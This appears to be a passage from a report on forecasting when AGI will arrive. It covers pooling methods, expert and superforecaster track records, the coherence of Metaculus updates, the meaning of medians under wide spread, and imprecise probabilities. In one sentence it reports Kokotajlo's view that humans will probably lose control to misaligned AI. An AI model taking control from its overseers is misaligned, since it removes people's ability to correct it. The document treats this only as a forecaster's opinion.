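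The forecasters in the three-influences example each know a different part of the truth, and averaging combines those parts. Kokotajlo and Erdil look more like Ines and Karl, because they have seen much of the same evidence and disagree about which model to trust. A linear pool therefore suits them better than it would suit forecasters with separate evidence, such as two economists with different data on inflation. Employees of rival AI companies may also hold separate evidence. Nobody can use past results to settle whether a linear pool is the right choice for AGI forecasts, because "on average" refers to a long series of forecasts and AGI will arrive at most once.

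Knüppel and Krüger propose a "centered linear pool", which moves every distribution to the same mean before averaging, so the result leaves out disagreement about the mean. It did better than the ordinary linear pool in simulations and on inflation forecasts. Applying it to Ines's and Karl's forecasts in years would move Karl's distribution 22.5 years earlier and put 18% of the combined probability in the past. Centering the logarithms of the waiting times avoids putting any probability in the past and gives the same result as the geometric mean of dates in the table, with a median of 11 years. Averaging the dates at each percentile also gives less excess width than a linear pool when the individual forecasts are sound, but Krüger proves that the result isn't fully calibrated either.

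### Two points and a range

Earlier analyses of the 2023 survey averaged the researchers' probabilities for each year. When Adamczewski reanalysed it for AI Impacts, he considered using the geometric mean of odds instead, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If one expert says 10% and another says 1%, the average is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If the second expert says 0.1% instead, the average only falls to 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. He couldn't use it on the survey because many researchers had answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result regardless of the others.

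He chose the median, partly for convenience. Taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, but with averages the two procedures give different curves. The choice greatly affects the curve's shape. In the early years a minority of experts with high probabilities pulls the average above the median, and in later centuries a minority with low probabilities pulls it down. For machines doing every occupation, the averaged curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. The median curve always concentrates its probability in a narrower range of years, so it looks more confident than the averaged one.

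Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement. He is much more confident that summaries of the result should give two points on the curve and the range between experts, rather than only the year with a 50% chance. After combining the questions about tasks and occupations, he gets a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts gave chances from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

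The two points and the range are both needed. The points alone could suggest that experts broadly agree on 20% by 2048. The range does not give a combined forecast, and part of it comes from how the questions were worded.

Reporting two points on the combined forecast also reveals differences between pooling methods that the median alone may not show. For Ines and Karl, the linear and logarithmic pools have medians less than 3 years apart, and both reach a 20% chance after about 2 years. But the logarithmic pool reaches 80% after 15 years, while the linear pool takes 46.

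## What past forecasts show about how far to trust new ones

A good record is the most obvious reason to give one forecaster more weight than another. Nobody has a record of dating AGI correctly because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, AGI has not arrived. Existing records cover other questions, such as which countries would build nuclear weapons or how well AI would do on a mathematics test. They justify giving extra weight to a forecaster's date for AGI decades away only if skill at those questions carries over to dating AGI.

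### Old predictions of AI

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, so a range from 1980 to 2020 would become 2000. In 34 of them, that year was 16 to 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had passed followed a similar pattern.

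The paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, but this finding came from a misread spreadsheet column. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed this was a mistake, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field. AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54% of their predictions, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The groups did differ, but this doesn't show which was more accurate.

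The 15 failures are weak evidence of poor judgement. Until human-level AI arrives, every predicted date that passes counts as a failure, and reducing a prediction to one year discards any doubt the forecaster expressed. Published predictions probably also favour early dates. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* suggests that optimists are more likely to become AI experts and that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published.

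Old forecasts in other fields are hard to learn from too, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Many are too vague to score. In one from 1964, automation was expected to advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might or might not include a machine good only at IQ tests. Most also lack a stated probability. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but badly overconfident if they claimed 90%.

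### Political forecasts after 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some long-range forecasts that avoid these problems. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders, including secessions. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored the answers after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

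Their main measure was the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. These are the results at 25 years:

| Subject and group | Average probability given to changes that happened | Average probability given to changes that didn't | Brier score |
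|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Borders, experts | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |

Someone who knew in advance how common such changes would be, and gave every country that probability, would have scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. All four groups beat this, so forecasting 25 years ahead is not hopeless. Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons, where the experts were already slightly ahead at five years and kept their lead.

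The evidence is thin, though. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status, and Tetlock had chosen slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country.

The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The experts on nuclear proliferation gave 5% within 10 years and 11% within 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. Nobody did in either period, so the experts scored better. But the experts and the others gave almost the same longer forecasts, at 29% and 30% within 50 years and 40% and 42% within 100, so giving the experts more weight would hardly change the combined forecast for those periods.

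A nuclear war before 2007 would have reversed the ranking, giving the experts an average Brier score of 0.85 and the others 0.73. Records on AGI have the same weakness, because anyone who gives AGI a very low probability in the near future scores well every year until it arrives. Even so, Tetlock and colleagues note that people who favour using records can reply that sceptics would have to be certain some abrupt change had made the past useless as a guide before giving the best past forecasters no extra weight at all.

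### The first scores for AI forecasts

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' final median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the AI experts'. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened. The ratio between them is this report's calculation.

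| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

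The ratios show how far a reader should shift trust from the superforecasters to the experts on AI. Suppose the reader starts by trusting both groups equally and treats each as one forecaster. If the four outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, giving the experts 98% of the weight. But all four depended largely on how fast language models improved. If they count as a single outcome with a ratio between 2.2 and 3.7, the experts should get only 68% to 79% of the weight.

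Even this advantage is specific to AI. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in green technology, but were less accurate there. For the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Perhaps experts tend to expect fast progress in their own fields, and happened to be right about AI.

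Changing the weights can't correct a mistake that both groups share. Any weighted average of their dates falls between 2046 and 2060. If both groups underestimated the pace of AI, the best forecast might be earlier than 2046.

The results support combining forecasts more than choosing one forecaster or group to trust. Individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming the current trend would continue. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still didn't beat the trend rule.

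The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants with better short-range scores differed from the others in their views on catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the scores were almost no help in deciding which long-range view to trust. However, risk by 2100 is a different question from the date of AGI. More of the tournament's questions come due in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

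### Eighteen months of faster progress

More recent forecasts of AI progress have also mostly been too slow. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd also found that some of his own forecasts had been much too slow, although he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. The table combines examples from his article with the LEAP experts' forecast for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that might each take a doctoral student several days.

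| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | LEAP experts: 75% by 2030. Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

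The last outcome was OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. LEAP's experts had come closer than the researchers in the 2024 survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. On the question as asked, that forecast correctly put the chance above 50% and earns a Brier score of 0.16.

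The timing was much more surprising. If the 60% forecast assumed a constant hazard rate over about 15 years, it implied only about a 7% chance of a solution in the first 14 months. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027. By the same calculation, a LEAP expert who gave 81% by 2040 would have given 12% for those 14 months, and one who gave 30% would have given 3%. The early date therefore favours the more optimistic expert by about 4 to 1, whereas knowing only that the solution came before 2040 would favour them by less than 3 to 1.

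Another LEAP forecast already looked too low before the survey closed. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, METR added an Anthropic model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

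The experts' forecast implies a doubling time of about seven months. That was roughly the average pace since 2019, but in early April Kokotajlo had already cut his estimate to four months. With a four-month doubling time, 1.5 hours in April would become about 6.4 hours by the end of December. The panelists may not have thought in doubling times, but people who trusted the older trend would be expected to give the same answer.

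Todd explains his own errors in a similar way. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose numbers halfway between the fast and slow trends, but the fast trend continued. He also misjudged how steady progress changes test scores. If each step of progress doubles a low score, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

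### How much weight these results can bear

Most of these forecasts depended on whether the faster trend would continue. If AI had returned to its earlier pace, the superforecasters would probably have been the more accurate group on many of the same questions. Getting five such questions right is therefore much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than correctly predicting five unrelated events.

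The people scoring the forecasts also had a stake in the results. Todd chose which of his forecasts to discuss and had publicly argued for taking early dates seriously, and the Forecasting Research Institute was scoring its own tournament. Other people can check the test scores and revenue figures, but Todd's assessment of company leaders' predictions is informal. He suggests that what they predicted for six months ahead would have taken 6 to 18 months. The same rule gives a range of 5 to 15 years for a five-year prediction, but 18 months of evidence does not show that the rule holds over such a long period.

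A more basic difficulty is that short-range questions mostly test the pace of progress, while a predicted date also depends on the distance left to go. Suppose Ana thinks AGI is 20 years of progress away at the 2024 pace and expects that pace to continue, so she predicts AGI in 20 years. Ben thinks it is 60 years of progress away but expects the pace to double, so he predicts 30 years. If the pace does double, Ben will have the better record on benchmarks, even though he predicted a later date for AGI. Ana should then shorten her forecast to 10 years, but Ben's success gives her no reason to adopt his estimate of the distance.

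Which records matter also depends on the event being forecast. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. That record is relevant to forecasts of full automation, which depend partly on how quickly the rest of the economy can use AI, but it is little help in predicting when AI will outperform human AI researchers.

### A test that needs no final outcome

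We can spot some forecasting mistakes before we know the outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance of AGI by 2040 but expects that next year, on average, she will say 40%. She already has reason to say 40%. If her forecasts are coherent, today's probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. She should therefore not expect her probability for a fixed year to rise or fall on average.

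This doesn't mean that it should rise as often as it falls. One reader of *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gave the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day and asking whether a zero will come up within ten days. The chance starts at 65%. If no zero comes up, it falls to 61% after one day, 41% after five and 10% after nine. The forecast falls day after day, but there was nothing wrong with the starting figure. On the first day it has a 90% chance of falling to 61% and a 10% chance of jumping to 100%, and these average out:

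0.9 × 0.613 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.651.

The same applies to AGI. With a constant hazard of 3.5% a year, at the end of 2026 the chance of AGI by the end of 2040 is 39%. A year later, that chance will be 37% if AGI has not arrived and 100% if it has. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is still 39%.

Each year that passes without AGI lowers a coherent forecaster's probability that it will arrive by any fixed year, and moves the median date later for someone who always says "twenty years". When a forecast moves earlier, something else must have caused it, such as new evidence, a corrected mistake or a change in who is forecasting.

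### The fall in the Metaculus estimate

Ord's Forethought essay describes one of the largest such moves. Over five years, the average Metaculus forecast of the wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. The passage of time explains only five years of that drop, so the predicted date moved about 40 years earlier.

When a forecast of the wait until AGI falls from 50 years to five over five years, whether the original forecast was unreasonable depends on how widely it spread its probability across possible arrival years. If both waits are medians and the hazard is constant, the original forecast gave a 1 − 2^(−10/50), or 13%, chance of AGI within ten years. Five years later, the chance of AGI by that same year was 50%.

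How likely should a coherent forecaster have thought such a rise? Call the chance *r*, and imagine that she stops forecasting as soon as her probability reaches 50%. Her average final probability must still be 13%. The cases in which she reaches 50% contribute at least 0.5*r* to that average, so

*r* ≤ 0.13/0.5 = 0.26.

So she could have given the rise up to a one in four chance. If her original forecast had been narrower, with only a 2% chance of AGI within ten years, the limit would be 4%, and the same change would be much stronger evidence of a mistake. The limit applies only to a year chosen in advance, because someone who looks back and picks the year with the largest rise will find surprising changes more often.

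One question can't establish a predictable drift, so *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* compares changes from one day to the next across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the crowd were slow to update, a rise would tend to follow a rise. Instead, a rise one day generally made a fall the next day more likely, probably because forecasts with few contributors are noisy. The questions with the most forecasts showed slight momentum over one day, but it was gone by the second. This is evidence against slow updating, but a test of daily changes would miss a crowd that takes years to accept a new trend.

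A combined forecast can also drift when no individual is deliberately slow to update. Suppose many people give an event an 80% chance, and news then cuts the reasonable figure to 10%. If only a few people return to the site each day to revise their forecasts, the combined figure will fall gradually because it still includes the old ones. Newcomers can also change it if their views differ from those of earlier forecasters.

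The Metaculus date for the first general AI system has moved both earlier and later. It became much earlier in the year to 2023, had moved more than a year and a half in the other direction by October 2025, and has since moved earlier again. Anyone who had extrapolated the trend in 2023 would have been wrong for about two years. The AI Futures forecasters have also moved their dates in both directions.

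LEAP provides a smaller example. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters estimated AI's impact by 2040 on a scale of technological importance that runs up to 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. An expected value for a fixed year should not drift predictably either. The superforecasters moved about twice as far, towards the experts, which fits the evidence that they had underestimated AI more than the experts had. But the panelists had all seen much the same news, so their revisions are far from 264 independent tests.

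If a forecaster has a good reason to think the Metaculus date will keep moving earlier, such as old forecasts that nobody has updated, she should make the whole expected change in her own forecast now rather than follow the crowd a little at a time. If her only reason is that the date has moved earlier before, the two years after 2023 are a reason to doubt that the trend will continue.

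## Whether an agreed central date means anything when the spread is large

A central date such as Metaculus's is one point on a very wide distribution. A sceptic might say the date would be worthless even if everyone agreed on it.

### The sceptical argument

The argument has three premises:

1. The spread of a typical AI forecast is greater than the distance from now to its central date.
2. A central date with a spread that large is no guide to anything.
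3. If a date is no guide to anything, agreement on it is empty.

The first premise is mostly true. It holds even for Kokotajlo's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder, which is one of the narrower ones. His median was about 15 months away, and his 90th percentile was another 29 months after that.

The second premise is false as it stands. Any event with a constant hazard, such as the decay of a radioactive atom, has an 80% interval about 3.2 times as wide as its median wait. The median wait is just under two hours for an atom of fluorine-18 and about 5,700 years for an atom of carbon-14. Nobody can say when either atom will decay, but the fluorine atom will almost certainly decay within a day and the carbon atom almost certainly won't. The two medians are therefore very informative, even though the spread in each case is much larger than the median wait.

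The median lifetime of a radioactive atom is useful because physicists know the shape of the distribution, so the median determines the rest of it. AI forecasters don't agree on a shape. The sceptic could therefore weaken the second premise to say that a median is a poor guide for anyone who doesn't know the spread around it, which is true but doesn't support the conclusion.

The third premise has a similar problem. A median doesn't determine the whole forecast, but two forecasters who agree on one know that any remaining disagreement is about how the probability is spread on either side of it. That disagreement can still be large.

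### The same median with different forecasts

The lognormal distribution described earlier makes it easy to change the spread without moving the median. Its "log-spread" is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the waiting time. About two thirds of the probability lies within a factor of 1.6 of the median when the log-spread is 0.5, and within a factor of 4.5 when it is 1.5.

Lena and Omar both give AGI a median of 10 years, but Lena's log-spread is 0.5 and Omar's is 1.5. Ruth has the same log-spread as Omar but a median of 5 years. For a median *m* and a log-spread *s*, the chance of arrival within *t* years is

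Φ(ln(*t*/*m*) / *s*),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years | Chance of waiting over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 10 years | 5 to 19 years | 0.8% | 8% | 1.4% |
| Omar | 10 years | 1.5 to 68 years | 21% | 32% | 23% |
| Ruth | 5 years | 0.7 to 34 years | 37% | 50% | 12% |

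Lena and Omar would give the same answer if asked only for a central date. But Omar thinks AGI within three years is about 26 times as likely as Lena does, and a wait of more than 30 years about 17 times as likely. A government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within three years would get opposite advice from them.

### Different medians with similar forecasts

Omar gives a 32% chance of arrival within five years and Ruth gives 50%, which is a modest difference for most purposes, even though Omar's median is twice as far away as Ruth's.

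Another way to measure their disagreement is to ask how well the actual date would show which of them was right. When AGI arrives, a reader can compare the probability densities that Ruth and Omar gave to that date. The ratio of the two is the strength of the evidence for one forecast over the other, and its natural logarithm measures that strength in units called nats. If Ruth's distribution is the true one, the average evidence in her favour is

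(ln 10 − ln 5)² / (2 × 1.5²) ≈ 0.11 nats.

That is a ratio of about 1.11 to 1, so a reader who began by trusting them equally would typically end up at about 53 to 47 in Ruth's favour. There is also a 41% chance that the date would favour Omar, whose forecast scores better if AGI takes more than about seven years. Learning the date of AGI would therefore do little to settle their disagreement, even though the date seems to be what they disagree about.

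It would tell the reader much more about Lena and Omar. For two lognormals with the same median, where *r* is the true log-spread and *s* is the other one, the average evidence for the true forecast is

ln(*s*/*r*) + *r*²/(2*s*²) − 1/2.

If Lena is right, this is 0.65 nats, enough to move even odds to about 66 to 34. If Omar is right, it is 2.9 nats, enough to move even odds to about 95 to 5. The second figure is larger because very early and very late dates would then be common, and Lena gives them almost no probability. By this measure, Lena and Omar, who agree on the median, are at least six times as far apart as the two who disagree about it.

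Ord thinks much of the public argument about AI dates is this kind of slight disagreement. In his Forethought essay, he describes how some people stress that AI could transform the world within a few years, while others stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Both claims are true on Ord's own distribution. The first group is pointing to a possibility that would matter a great deal, and the second is comparing probabilities.

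### What a median still conveys

A median limits what else the forecaster can believe. Any period entirely before or entirely after the median can have at most a 50% chance of containing the event. Someone whose median for an event is 2040 can't also think it's more likely than not to happen before 2029.

A large shift in the median is informative even when the spread is wide. The average Metaculus forecast of the wait until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5. If the log-spread was 1.5 throughout, the chance of AGI within five years of the forecast rose from 6% to 50%. With the same log-spread, a shift from 12 years to 10 would raise that chance only from 28% to 32%, too little to justify new plans.

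People often misread even a correctly stated median. Ord expects almost everyone to hear "4 years" as "between 3 and 5 years", and to feel entitled to complain if nothing has happened by the named year. But even if the forecast is perfect, the event should come later than the median half the time. Ord worries that if the *AI 2027* scenario has not come true by the end of 2027, people will dismiss everyone associated with it. He suggests that a policymaker who understood Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution would sum it up as "you have no idea when it will happen". He considers this better than "4 years", though it undersells the forecast. Giving two points on the curve, as Adamczewski recommends, would be better than either and hardly longer, for example "one chance in ten by next year, and one in ten of waiting more than 25 years".

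### Kokotajlo and Erdil in November 2026

Two central dates can be far apart even when the probabilities behind them are closer, as in the conversation Patel hosted between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Patel had planned the conversation as a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than he expected.

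Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50% and Erdil puts it at about 20%, though in the conversation itself Erdil said 10% to 20% over the next three years. The dispute is largely about whether better AI could keep speeding up AI research if computing power stayed fixed and data stayed roughly fixed. Erdil accepts that this might produce about ten years of progress in six months, but thinks the evidence doesn't justify a high probability.

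The dates 2027 and 2040 are for different events, so the gap between them doesn't measure the disagreement. In the debate, Kokotajlo was also more cautious than "expects superintelligence in 2027" suggests. He said it was slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would probably accelerate a lot afterwards. If we assume these chances are 55% and 80%, and that the acceleration would be quick enough, the chance of superintelligence in 2027 is 44%. 2027 could then be his most likely year without being his median.

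The probabilities of an explosion before 2029 are easier to compare because they are for the same event. If Kokotajlo's figure is 50% and Erdil's is 20%, an explosion by then would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by 2.5 to 1, and the absence of one would favour Erdil's by 1.6 to 1. Neither outcome would show that the less favoured forecast had been unreasonable.

Kokotajlo and Erdil both thought the difference in probability was not huge, and that society needs a sensible plan on either figure. Whether the difference matters depends on the plan. A precaution is worthwhile if its cost is less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the probability of the event. If it would prevent a loss 20 times its cost, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so both should want it. If it would prevent a loss only three times its cost, the threshold rises to 33%, and only Kokotajlo should want it.

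They do disagree about some measures. Kokotajlo thinks humans will probably lose control to misaligned AI unless companies slow down substantially, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. The gap between 20% and 50% may explain part of this, but they also differ over how well powerful AI systems would treat people, and agreeing on a date would not settle that.

### Whether the probabilities are worth using

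All this assumes that 20% and 50% mean something. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases or to a well-supported theory. There are no similar cases for extinction caused by AI, and no theory like the one that relates the size of asteroids to how often they hit the Earth. The estimates therefore rest on the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They don't object to such forecasts as research or as a help to private decision-makers, but they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom must give those people reasons they can examine.

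A good track record doesn't solve the problem, because mistakes about rare events barely affect it. The essay compares a hypothetical forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who is identical except for never going below 1%. A judge would need around a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic scoring rule, or around a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would have the better score.

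The argument is weaker when applied to dates, because the probabilities that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about are not small. They range from 10% to somewhat over 50%. In the essay's calculation, the number of forecasts needed under the logarithmic rule is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the lowest probability that the cautious forecaster will give. Raising that minimum from 1% to 20% would reduce the number of forecasts from a hundred million to somewhere near a thousand. No one has made nearly that many forecasts about AGI, but a forecaster could have a record that long on other AI questions.

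Opinions about dates also vary less than opinions about extinction risk. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, a ratio of about 8. The experts' median forecast put advanced AI 24 years away and the superforecasters' put it 38 years away, a ratio of about 1.6.

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI milestones are easier to forecast, and that skill at forecasting them is some evidence of future skill. They object that the outcomes being forecast are ambiguous or trivial. In 2024 Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure, but only because the question was about graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought gave policymakers little information. They also criticise estimates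 of when AGI will come that assume it needs about as much computation as a human brain. These are good reasons to distrust some predicted dates, but not to ignore all of them.

*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (Hickman, 2024) defends giving forecasts as numbers. Hickman worked for Metaculus at the time and had previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. She argues that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in words such as "negligible", which readers interpret very differently. Numbers also make it easier to follow a changing situation. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Metaculus's estimate of the chance of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. On 9 February, Al Jazeera published an article headed "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". One successful forecast proves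 little, and wars have far more precedents than AGI, but readers could see from the numbers how opinion was moving.

Hickman gives another example that supports her case in a way she may not have intended. Someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, but also gives a 1% chance to a cyberattack that uses AI and shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the extinction risk to one in a thousand if that happened. These three numbers can't all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a risk of one in a thousand after it already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the original figure. Nobody could have found the mistake if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

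Hickman answers only part of the objection, because being able to find mistakes in a set of probabilities doesn't make them accurate. But doubting the probabilities doesn't justify a particular policy either. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. One reader replied that they can't be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a range of possible risks, even if the true risk is negligible. This is sensible, but someone still has to decide how wide the range should be.

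### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Some philosophers think the right response to poor evidence is a range of probabilities rather than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes a person's beliefs as a committee whose members each have an ordinary probability distribution. If the members' probabilities for AGI by 2035 run from 10% to 60%, the person's opinion is no more exact than that range.

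This is different from having a wide distribution over dates. Omar's forecast is very wide, but it still gives AGI exactly a 21.1% chance of arriving within three years. Someone who couldn't choose between Omar's forecast and Lena's would have a precise median of 10 years, but an imprecise chance of AGI within three years, from 0.8% to 21.1%. If they added Ruth's forecast, the median would also be imprecise, from 5 to 10 years.

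The main argument for ranges is that a single number can't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a coin land heads in about half of 100 tosses should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads. For an untested coin that might be biased either way, symmetry also suggests 50%. Defenders of ranges would give 50% for the first coin and a range for the second, possibly as wide as 0 to 100%. A forecaster who uses single numbers can reply that the difference in evidence will show up later, because one more toss should hardly change the first probability but could change the second a lot.

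Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, gives a stranger example. A man in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to be exactly 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste. Elga feels the pull of a range here, but argues that perfectly rational people always have precise probabilities. His argument uses two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow:

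- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Someone who accepts both bets is certain to gain $5. Suppose instead that a person's probability of rain is a range from 10% to 80%. At 10%, the expected value of Bet A is +$12.50 and that of Bet B is −$7.50. At 80%, they are −$5 and +$10. Each bet has a positive expected value at some probabilities in her range and a negative one at others, so it seems that she may refuse either. But then she may refuse both and give up a certain $5, even though she knew from the start that both offers were coming. She could avoid this by using the midpoint of her range, 45%, for every bet, but then the width of her range would make no difference to her bets.

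The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers have since found a rule for choosing with probability ranges that forbids refusing both bets, and that Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum. The rule gives odd results in other cases. One reply to Elga, *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, starts from the difficulty of representing agnosticism with precise probabilities. Even if no rule worked perfectly, that might show only that people with poor evidence face hard choices, and it wouldn't show that their evidence supports an exact number.

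A more practical problem for AI forecasts is that a range can be too wide to learn from. If someone puts the probability of AGI by 2036 anywhere from 10% to 60%, and then sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if AGI comes by then as if it doesn't, Bayes' rule moves the range to between 69% and 97%. But a range of 0 to 100% would stay the same, because evidence of limited strength can't move a probability of exactly 0 or 1, and the updated probabilities in between would still fill the whole range. Someone who believes the date is completely unknowable in this sense couldn't learn anything about it from METR's findings or from decades without AGI. Few sceptics can want that, since they usually cite evidence themselves.

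A narrower range is often enough to make a decision. If a person's range is 10% to 60%, a precaution that prevents a loss 20 times its cost is worth buying at every probability in the range, so they don't need a more exact number. If the precaution prevents a loss only three times its cost, it is worth buying at some probabilities in the range but not at others, so the range doesn't settle the decision. A precise forecast of 33% wouldn't settle it either if the person holding it didn't trust it.

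### Acting on a wide forecast

Ord warns policymakers against two mistakes. The first is to pick whichever date they like from the credible range. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it will stay quiet just because experts consider that possible too. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which is unlikely to happen until transformative AI is about to arrive and only crude responses are left.

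He recommends hedging instead, by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little in this way. But professionals who already work on AI risk may do it too much, to the point of betting on an early date and neglecting projects that take years.

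Ord's example of a slow project is a book. He allows about five years for planning, selling, writing and publishing it, and for it to have an effect. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value, assuming it is worthless if AI comes first and unaffected if AI comes later. Under the same assumptions with AGI as the event, the book would keep 92% of its value on Lena's forecast, 68% on Omar's and 50% on Ruth's. Even on Ruth's forecast, an author should write the book if it would otherwise do more than twice as much good as the best quick alternative. Ord notes that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that an option with a payoff after 5 to 10 years would remain the best one about half the time.

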